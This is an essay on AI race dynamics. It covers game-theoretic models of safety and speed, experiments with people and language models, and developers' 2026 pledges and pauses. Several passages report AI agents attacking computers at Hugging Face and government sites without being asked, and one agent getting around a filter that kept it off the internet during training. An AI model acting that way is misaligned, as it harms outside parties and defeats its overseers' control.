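More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety brings a larger advantage. If both states know that they are equally capable and enmity is 1, each chooses a safety level of 2/m, where m is the decisiveness of the race, or full safety if m is below 2. The chance of disaster is then zero when m is 2, 50 per cent when m is 4 and 80 per cent when m is 10.

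Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the making of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to get there. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but the United States went ahead with the first test after calculations made this look improbable. The war may explain the secrecy and haste just as well as the growing certainty does.

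Knowledge of a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less. Suppose m is 10, enmity is full, and one state is known to lead by 1, which is as much as its rival could gain by dropping all safety work. The leader then keeps its safety level at about 0.9 and wins 89 per cent of the time. The chance of disaster is about 18 per cent, compared with 80 per cent when the states are equal. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge does when m is below 6, and more dangerous when m is above 6.

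Four historical cases illustrate the effects of information. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of missiles it didn't have, and the US Air Force privately believed that the United States was far behind. The Americans hurried to build their own, and by 1961 they had 40 to the Soviets' 4. The launch of Sputnik showed everyone that the two countries were close in space technology, and the United States sped up its satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most countries without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are and don't try to catch up. These cases show how the model works but don't test it, since each was chosen to represent a different combination of gap size (large or small) and information (public or private).

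A wide gap between rivals doesn't always lower the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models rival states, finds that if the states are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves a risky technology unused until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that, in related work, a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high.

In the main model, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. When the loser also runs risky tests, both states take less care, because each bears some of the risk the other creates and gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version seems closer to AI, where developers that are behind also release their systems.

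### Whether more rivals mean more danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off, which can happen because a firm that drops out doesn't stop the others. The paper finds that mergers, regulation of resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

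In Polborn's 2025 model, two rivals could be more dangerous than ten, nearly the opposite of the result from the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The models differ in how carelessness causes harm. In the Armstrong model, a careless team adds to the risk only if it wins. Each team is less likely to win in a larger field, so it has less reason to be careful. In Polborn's model, the least careful player sets the risk for everybody. A player therefore faces the full danger of its own carelessness however many rivals it has, but gains less from it in a larger field. Whether mergers between AI developers would make the world safer depends partly on which model is right.

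### Firms that can speed up and slow down

In most of these models, competitors choose their safety level once. Real developers can change speed and respond to each other, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), which determines how fast its capabilities grow. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing.

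There is no risk while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm goes above it, both face a *hazard*, an annual risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. The hazard can grow as that firm gets further above the threshold. Two firms that stay exactly on the threshold, developing at speed g, are pacing.

If a firm has capability A and its rival has capability B, the firm earns profits at a rate of

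e^(αA − βB)

Fudenberg and Koh model a firm's profit as rising at rate α with its own progress and falling at rate β with its rival's. They assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose α is 0.10, β is 0.06 and g is 0.5. If both firms race, their profits grow by 4 per cent a year until disaster strikes. If both pace, profits grow by 2 per cent a year without risk. Racing adds 2 percentage points of growth a year, so the firms do equally well either way when the hazard costs them the same amount:

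hazard = (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.04 = 2% a year

Below 2 per cent, joint racing pays both firms more than joint pacing. Above it, joint pacing pays more.

Above a second cutoff for the hazard, racing is no longer the best reply to a rival that always races. If a firm is slightly ahead of such a rival and exactly on the threshold, pacing for a while means giving up growth of (1 − g)α, or 5 percentage points a year, but avoiding the hazard for as long as the firm keeps its lead. The rival's progress hurts the firm equally whether it races or paces, so β does not affect the choice. The firm therefore gains by pacing if the hazard is above 5 per cent.

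The next table uses a constant hazard and gives the value of all future profits, discounted at 8 per cent a year, as a multiple of current annual profit. The columns for a firm that races alone or paces alone assume that neither firm ever changes its speed.

| Annual hazard | Both pace | Both race | Race alone | Pace alone | Equilibria when firms can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 | Only racing |
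| 4% | 16.7 | 12.5 | 20.0 | 7.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% | 16.7 | 10.0 | 14.3 | 6.7 | Only pacing |

The last column covers two patterns of behaviour, racing forever and the pacing strategy. Fudenberg and Koh don't show that these are the only possible equilibria. With a hazard below 2 per cent, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, because either could guarantee itself more by racing, but they might, for example, take turns to develop. Fudenberg and Koh rule out everything except joint racing only if the discount rate and the hazard add up to more than a threshold, which is 34 per cent a year with these numbers.

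### Pollution, mistrust and fear

When the hazard is below 2 per cent, the two firms are in a deadlock game. Each gets 20 if both race and 16.7 if both pace themselves, so they have no collective action problem with each other, and neither promises nor inspections would slow them down.

Outsiders may still have a great deal to lose. A hazard of 1 per cent a year adds up to an 18 per cent chance of disaster over twenty years, and Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that the firms would lose in a disaster. Pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms cared about any of the wider losses. As with pollution, others bear part of the harm, and a charge could change what the firms choose. If firms above the threshold had to pay more than a sixth of their profits, joint pacing would be more profitable for them than joint racing.

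Between 2 and 5 per cent, the firms would be in a prisoner's dilemma if they had to choose their speeds permanently. At 4 per cent, a firm gets 20 if it races while the other paces, and 16.7 if both pace. If the firms can respond to each other, this becomes an assurance game. Suppose each firm paces until it notices the other racing, which takes a year. A firm that starts to race then gets 12.9, less than the 16.7 it would get by pacing, and the other firm gets 11.9. If both race from the start, each gets 12.5. A firm should therefore pace if it thinks there is at least a 13 per cent chance that the other will. The firms could still end up racing, which would be a coordination failure in the narrow sense.

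Above 5 per cent, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, though pacing still is. A firm that leads on the threshold would rather slow down for a while, even against a rival that always races, because racing would put its own profits in too much danger.

The model therefore describes a race to the bottom only in part. Competition enters the model through β, the rate at which one firm's progress lowers the other's profit. The gap between the two cutoffs is (1 − g)β, or 3 percentage points in the example, so the middle region would disappear if β were zero. A higher β widens that region by lowering the hazard at which both firms would prefer to pace. It leaves the upper cutoff at 5 per cent, so it doesn't make firms more willing to slow down against a rival that always races.

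### What makes pacing easier

Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall from 2 and 5 per cent to 1 and 2.5 per cent. But faster safety research doesn't always remove the danger of a race. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, joint racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

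Fudenberg and Koh convert a rising hazard into an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point with each year of racing. The effective hazard is then about 4.4 per cent for a firm that discounts future profits at 8 per cent a year, and about 3.5 per cent for one that discounts them at 12 per cent. The less patient firm is more willing to race because it cares less about the later years, when the hazard is highest.

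Whether firms will pause also depends on where they start. If both are already above the threshold, they can pause until safety catches up, but they remain in danger while they wait and their profits don't grow. With a constant hazard of 4 per cent, two tied firms prefer to pause if safety will catch up within about 5.8 years, and race on if it would take longer. Firms that would accept a pause early may therefore not find it worthwhile later.

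### Hidden progress and mistrust

AI developers can use a new model internally before anyone outside knows how capable it is. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds.

| Annual hazard | Longest delay at which the firms can keep pacing |
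|---|---|
| 1% | They cannot pace at any delay |
| 2.1% | About 7 months |
| 3% | About 6 years |
| 4% | About 16 years |
| 6% | Any delay |

With these numbers, a delay of several months matters only if the hazard is close to 2 per cent. Joint racing is still an equilibrium at every delay, because a firm that expects the other to race has no reason to hold back alone. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in the firms could report internal progress and shorten the delay.

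This differs from the earlier finding that teams are safest when they know nothing. In the models behind that finding, everyone chooses only once, so a competitor that learns its rival is close behind can only cut safety. When firms can respond to each other, seeing a rival slow down gives them a reason to slow down too.

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. In *Racing to Ruin*, a paper from that July, the same two economists study how mistrust might keep firms that feel this way from stopping (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In their model, a firm that stops can never start again, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. They do so at the latest when the annual risk of disaster exceeds the percentage that another year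 of development would add to a firm's profits if its rival stood still. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

The outcome also depends on trust, meaning how strongly each firm believes that the other is rational and not a type that never stops. If trust is low, firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels, they may stop at once or race until disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

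Better monitoring can backfire at intermediate levels of trust. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Very fast monitoring solves this problem, because a firm can then expect its rival to stop almost immediately after it does.

### What the three regions depend on

The three regions in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* depend on there being only two firms. A third firm could race and push the frontier above the threshold while the first two paced, exposing all three to the hazard.

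The model also assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. A race would be less dangerous than the model implies if more capable AI systems helped with safety research. It would be more dangerous if racing firms took researchers and computing power away from safety, as they do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

Both firms must also know where the threshold is and agree on the hazard, because a firm that thinks the hazard is low enough will race whatever the other believes. Real developers have no agreed measure of progress in safety research, so they might also disagree about whether they were pacing at all. This kind of uncertainty makes an agreement harder to keep, as it does with the climate thresholds that Barrett studied.

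The cutoffs of 2 and 5 per cent come from invented numbers for growth, rivalry and safety progress. The model shows what to measure, but we can't tell from it which region AI developers are in now.

### Races between states

The historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), he saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI as of June 2026.

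The usual argument for racing is that slowing down would hand the lead to a rival. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of this argument to the investors Leopold Aschenbrenner and Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". A government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see how much it could lose by coming second.

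The payoffs above support this argument if the rival will race regardless. At a hazard of 4 per cent, a firm that paces alone gets 7.7 instead of 12.5, and the danger remains because the rival is still above the threshold. A state in the same position would lose its influence over the technology without making the world safer.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that such a race defeats its own purpose. They start from two assumptions that could motivate the United States to race: that artificial superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally and put their survival first. They argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it would increase the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy.

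The risk of war follows most directly. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has reason to attack before that happens. Suppose it would lose 80 if the rival won the race, but only 40 on average if it launched a strike that stopped the rival's project, including the risk of a wider war. It does better to strike, but it would not if losing the race meant losing only 20. The more valuable victory is, the more reason the other side has to prevent it by force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on Katzke and Futerman, warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

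Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma (another name for an assurance game) and that cooperation is achievable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

The first two risks threaten the governments that decide whether to race. The danger to democracy may deter them less, because a government might welcome the extra power even though its citizens would not. The risks also deter a government only if it believes they are large. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence and win before its rival reacts will still see a prisoner's dilemma.

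States may also care more than firms about being ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, β could be larger than α for states, so equal progress by both sides would leave each less secure. The paper excludes this case, but its formulas suggest that both states would prefer joint pacing to joint racing even without any risk of disaster, as in an ordinary arms race. Each would still be tempted to race while the other paced, so an agreement would need monitoring and a credible response to cheating.

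A state that is ahead has a further reason to hesitate. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead by slowing down while the follower catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that tries this with a rival that never slows down loses only about 1.5 per cent of its expected profits. The loss could be much larger for a government that believes its survival depends on the lead. Such a government might insist on terms that preserve its lead, and its rival would have little reason to accept them.

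## How people and AI developers behave under race pressure

Formal models show how rational rivals would act, but real people and companies may act differently. Direct evidence is scarce and comes mainly from a recent experiment with human players, similar tests on language models, and the conduct of AI developers in 2026, when AI agents carried out cyberattacks without being asked to.

### A race between paid volunteers

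In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

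The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In every round, players also earned 1 point each if both played Safe and 2 each if both played Unsafe. If only one played Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. But a winner who had played Unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. Playing Unsafe in only half the rounds halved that chance. The loser always kept the points from each round.

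If both players always play Safe, each expects 59 points, 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds. If both always play Unsafe, each expects 68(1 − p). Both players are therefore better off both playing Unsafe than both playing Safe until p reaches about 13 per cent, and they face a dilemma only above that level. If one always plays Unsafe and the other always plays Safe, the Unsafe player expects 121.6(1 − p) and the Safe player expects 5.4.

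| Maximum risk (p) | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 59 | 47.6 | 85.1 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |

The researchers did not run the 30 per cent version, so none of their three versions was a prisoner's dilemma for players who stick to one kind of move. Players who switch between Safe and Unsafe moves face another temptation. Suppose p is 90 per cent, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A single Unsafe move is then enough to win by half a step. It carries a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, but raises the player's expected score from 59 points to 99. The player takes the whole prize by cutting safety slightly, like the builder who spends slightly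 less on it than a competitor. A rival who responds with an Unsafe move draws level again.

### What the volunteers did

The results supported neither of the researchers' main preregistered hypotheses. The researchers expected players to choose Safe more often at a risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and they expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. From the second round on, the 338 players in the main analysis chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict their Unsafe moves.

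The first of these results is odd because the incentives change so much with the level of risk. When the risk is 60 per cent, somebody choosing between always Safe and always Unsafe should choose Safe only if they are at least 68 per cent sure that their rival will too. When it is 90 per cent, a 3 per cent chance is enough. Either the players paid little attention to the size of the risk, or they were following strategies between those two extremes.

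At a risk of 10 per cent, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The lower risk may not explain the difference from the other versions, because the researchers added this version later and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the others. Once the analysis allows for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

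The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the opponent's last move was the most robust predictor in their main analysis. A player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just played Safe would have about a 70 per cent chance if the opponent had just played Unsafe. This could be retaliation or fear of losing ground, but two people who both like Unsafe moves would also appear to copy each other. The type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance allows for lasting differences between pairs. For a player who had just played Safe, it gives a rise from 50 to 57 per cent, just short of statistical significance, compared with 50 to 65 per cent in the main analysis.

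The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out the player's opening move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, though it may well do so.

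A setback in the game also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hit everyone. A player could escape the setback by losing the race. In the researchers' analysis of four simple strategies, the only equilibrium strategy at a 90 per cent risk is to start Safe and then copy the opponent, partly because staying half a step behind an Unsafe opponent avoids the risk. Above 92 per cent, Safe is the better reply even to a rival who always plays Unsafe. If the more reckless player's setback wiped out both players, Safe would bring 5.4(1 − p) against that rival, where p is the risk, and Unsafe would bring 68(1 − p), so Unsafe would be the better reply at any risk below certainty.

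### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5, 54 for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 for the Gemini models.

Players with similar averages can still behave differently. The opponent's last move best predicted what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. GPT-5-nano's moves depended more on the gap between the players, while two Gemini models responded more to the stated risk. Individual people also differed far more than repeated runs of the same model usually did. Replacing human players with copies of one model would therefore be misleading about how a mixed group of developers might behave.

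Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. Without further instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it led and 33 per cent when it was last, as one would expect if falling behind encourages risk. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model chose Unsafe more often when it led (63 per cent) than when it was last (50 per cent).

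It's unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't one of the seven above. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. Its Unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 per cent when it was shown the payoffs of each move, but with so few races the difference could be chance.

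### Cooperation in high-stakes stories

GT-HarmBench, the collection of AI risk scenarios based on six simple games, tests a wider range of situations. Cobben and colleagues gave 1,535 scenarios to 15 models, each playing against itself. In one scenario, two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The models reached the best joint outcome in 61 per cent of all cases, 47 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas and 57 per cent of stag hunts.

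If the models were responding mainly to incentives, they would cooperate much more in stag hunts than in prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash fits this pattern, reaching the best outcome in 85 per cent of stag hunts and 18 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. But Claude 4.5 Opus reached it in 70 per cent of stag hunts and 98 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas, and GPT-5.2 in 31 and 59 per cent. These two may have been responding to the moral tone of the stories. When the prisoner's dilemmas were presented as payoffs alone, without stories, the models defected about 91 per cent of the time on average.

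Cobben and colleagues also tested remedies by adding text to the scenarios. A trusted mediator who recommended a move to each side improved results by 31 percentage points, and binding contracts improved them by 3. In games of chicken, contracts made results worse. When told that the other side would swerve, models often drove straight on, and crashes rose from 6 to 38 per cent. Messages between the players had a similar effect. Reassurance about a rival can therefore do harm in games where each side wants the other to give way.

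### Anthropic changes its pledge

The strongest documentary evidence that competition weakens safety commitments comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did, and not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. It dropped that approach in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, and gave "a collective action problem" as the reason. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

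The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such a case, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

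Neither promise applies when Anthropic is tied with a rival whose safeguards are weak. Competition puts the most pressure on safety in that situation, which the old policy covered.

The promise to match careful competitors suits an assurance game, but it depends on evidence about all of them. With four competitors and an independent 90 per cent chance of getting that evidence for each, the chance of getting it for all four is about 66 per cent. Large groups in the minimum-effort experiments failed to coordinate for the same reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

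Pressure from competitors doesn't fully explain the change. According to the policy, the situation it describes had "not yet arisen". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says it was mainly about fixing design flaws. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that the old rules seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers within about two years, which he thought Anthropic couldn't achieve without slowing down drastically, possibly for years. He also notes that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and that the old text included the option of doing so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The original pledge was therefore less binding than many people believed.

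Karnofsky writes that slowing down so much might be a good idea if the rest of the industry were sure to do the same, but he doesn't find that plausible, and he doesn't see the race to powerful AI "as a coordination problem". His view seems to conflict with the official policy, though he is its main author, but the disagreement is partly about terms. A company can want everyone to slow down and still think that no amount of reassurance will make its rivals do it. That would be a collective action problem, but not a coordination failure in the narrow sense.

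Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't show that they are dangerous either. He says that more than nine months after Anthropic added stronger protections against the misuse of its models for weapons, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Without such evidence, rivals may not share the company's fears, which makes an agreement harder to reach.

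### Proposals to slow down together

Seven months after Anthropic gave up its old pledge, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies across the industry must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He warned that a commercial "race to the bottom" could make the dangers of AI worse. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, two developments had changed his mind: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked computers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

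Amodei proposed that each leading developer give independent evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so they can check whether the company does what it claims. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

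OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call for pacing and said his company would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." This looks like an assurance game, in which one company acts and another follows without any threat of punishment. The evaluators could provide the verification that such a game requires.

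But so far Altman has matched only the least demanding part of the plan, which is letting evaluators in. That doesn't slow development, so a company that wanted to keep racing while its rivals slowed down could agree to it too. Accepting a limit on progress would be a much better test of a company's willingness to slow down, but Amodei says some forms of coordination raise legal problems and need government support. Musk's agreement may also mean less than it seems. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Companies that did only this would keep building more capable systems in private, and such hidden progress makes mutual restraint hard to sustain.

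Amodei also believes that competition can raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he set out principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes a passage in which Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Skilled employees can move between rivals, as contracts and factories can, so if they prefer careful employers, competition for them raises standards. Zvi worries that candidates might name a practice only to please Anthropic. He also objects that the company takes part in the race to superintelligence in order to lead this "race to the top",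 and so encourages others to join both.

### Those who refused

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety and security reasons. An agreement would achieve little if he is right that each company has enough reason of its own to be careful, but if he is wrong, a single large developer outside the agreement could undo much of it.

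President Trump also rejected the idea. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If Trump believes that, he may prefer racing over mutual restraint, and the obstacle would be closer to deadlock than to mistrust. But he may only doubt that China would keep its side of a bargain, and we can't tell which from public statements.

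At the end of September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". An accord without penalties could still be useful if the companies are in an assurance game and the auditors' findings reach their competitors, but it would do little in a prisoner's dilemma.

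### Pauses that companies made alone

Developers also slowed down without an agreement to do so. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned run of this kind of training stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

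In September an OpenAI agent got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet during training. The company stopped that training run and then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

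These decisions are closest to the region of Fudenberg and Koh's model in which a firm slows down to protect its own profits, whatever its rival does. They don't fit a simple race, in which a company that stops alone loses ground for nothing. They don't fit an assurance game very well either, because neither company said that its pause depended on the other's.

But most of the pauses were short and covered only part of the companies' work. A developer that leads by several months can lose two weeks and stay ahead, and has more reason to pause if the alternative is another break-in. Shelving the release was probably a bigger sacrifice, but few customers would want an agent that attacks the wrong computers, so a company with no interest in wider risks might have made the same decision. The pauses show that developers will slow down for a danger to themselves, like the private setback in the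 experiment, but they are weaker evidence that developers would slow down for a danger that falls mostly on others.

### Other reasons to pause

OpenAI and Anthropic faced several other pressures at the same time. The attacks exposed faults that OpenAI had to fix, and the victims might have had grounds to sue. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry, and Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a share offering. Romero mentions the view that Amodei's essay was a marketing ploy ahead of the offering, though he takes Amodei's worries at face value.

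The share offering explains public statements better than it explains pauses. An essay about responsibility costs little and may impress investors, but delaying a product loses revenue just when a company wants its growth to look strong. Investors might still welcome a delay if they feared that another incident would bring lawsuits or a ban.

Since all these pressures overlapped, the timing of the pauses can't show which mattered most. Later conduct could.

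| Main reason for the pause | What the company would probably do |
|---|---|
| Fixing a security fault | Resume once the fault is fixed, whatever rivals or regulators do |
| Fear of lawsuits and regulators | Take most care where outsiders could be hurt or find out, and relax when the investigations end |
| A planned share offering | Publicise its restraint before the sale and drop costly measures afterwards |
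| Confidence that rivals will also pause | Extend the pause when rivals visibly hold back and end it when they don't |
| A comfortable lead | Pause only while ahead and resume when a rival catches up |
| Concern for outsiders | Accept large and lasting costs, even for risks that nobody could sue over |

According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had added enough safeguards. That fits the first explanation best, although a company worried about regulators would say the same. A long pause would be more informative if a rival released a much better model during it. If the company stayed paused anyway, that would show it wasn't merely using up a comfortable lead. Evaluators inside the company could also report whether it had continued development privately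 while delaying a public release.

Whether developers support binding rules is another test of their sincerity. In May 2025, Matthew Barnett knew of no AI company lobbying for a general slowdown. Anthropic has since shown some support for binding rules. In June 2026, Amodei announced a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and promised it substantial financial support. But a testing rule limits how companies release models, not necessarily how fast they develop them.

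### When talk of a race helps to cause one

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could itself make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, and that talk of one could help to bring it about.

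Whether talk can make matters worse depends on the game. In the 60 per cent version of the experiment, a player who is 75 per cent sure that the rival will always play Safe should do the same. If a speech about the rival's ambitions lowers that confidence to 60 per cent, the player should switch to Unsafe, although the payoffs haven't changed. A rival who sees the switch then has a good reason to follow. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk could make matters worse only by changing what the players want, for example by persuading them that a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

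The experiment can't show how strong this effect is, because Fernández Domingos and Han told every player that they were "competing for technological supremacy" and had no comparison group that read a neutral description. Some of the Unsafe play may have come from that wording. Repeating the experiment with the same payoffs and a different story would be an easy way to test this.

Talk of a race can also be self-serving. A developer that wants lighter rules or cheaper electricity can say that China will win without them, and one that has broken a promise can blame its competitors. Such claims may still be true, since companies do compete for customers and staff. But the self-interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't benefit from the claim, and to check whether the competitor is doing what the company says.

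Calls to slow down invite the same suspicion, because a slowdown can help whoever is ahead. Romero notes that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. Amodei wants any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead of China, and The Indian Express reports that he supports limits on China's access to advanced chips. He fears what an authoritarian state would do with such technology. But a Chinese government willing to slow down if others did would see an offer of restraint alongside an attempt to hold it back. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep the country out of global AI governance.

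## Competition that continues after AI systems work as intended

Even if developers stopped cutting corners on safety and every AI system did what its owner wanted (researchers call such a system *aligned* with its owner), the owners would still compete. If firms and states that leave more decisions to AI outgrow those that keep people in charge, human interests could gradually lose their influence over what happens. This is the long-run danger closest to Alexander's Moloch.

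Bostrom (2004) gave an early version of the argument in *The future of human evolution*. He describes futures in which unrestrained evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about.

How quickly something like this could happen depends on how much it costs to keep people in charge. Suppose firms that let AI make their decisions start with 10 per cent of a market, and their sales grow by a fixed percentage each year relative to those of firms run by people.

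| Yearly advantage of firms run by AI | Years until they have 90 per cent of the market |
|---|---|
| 1% | 442 |
| 5% | 90 |
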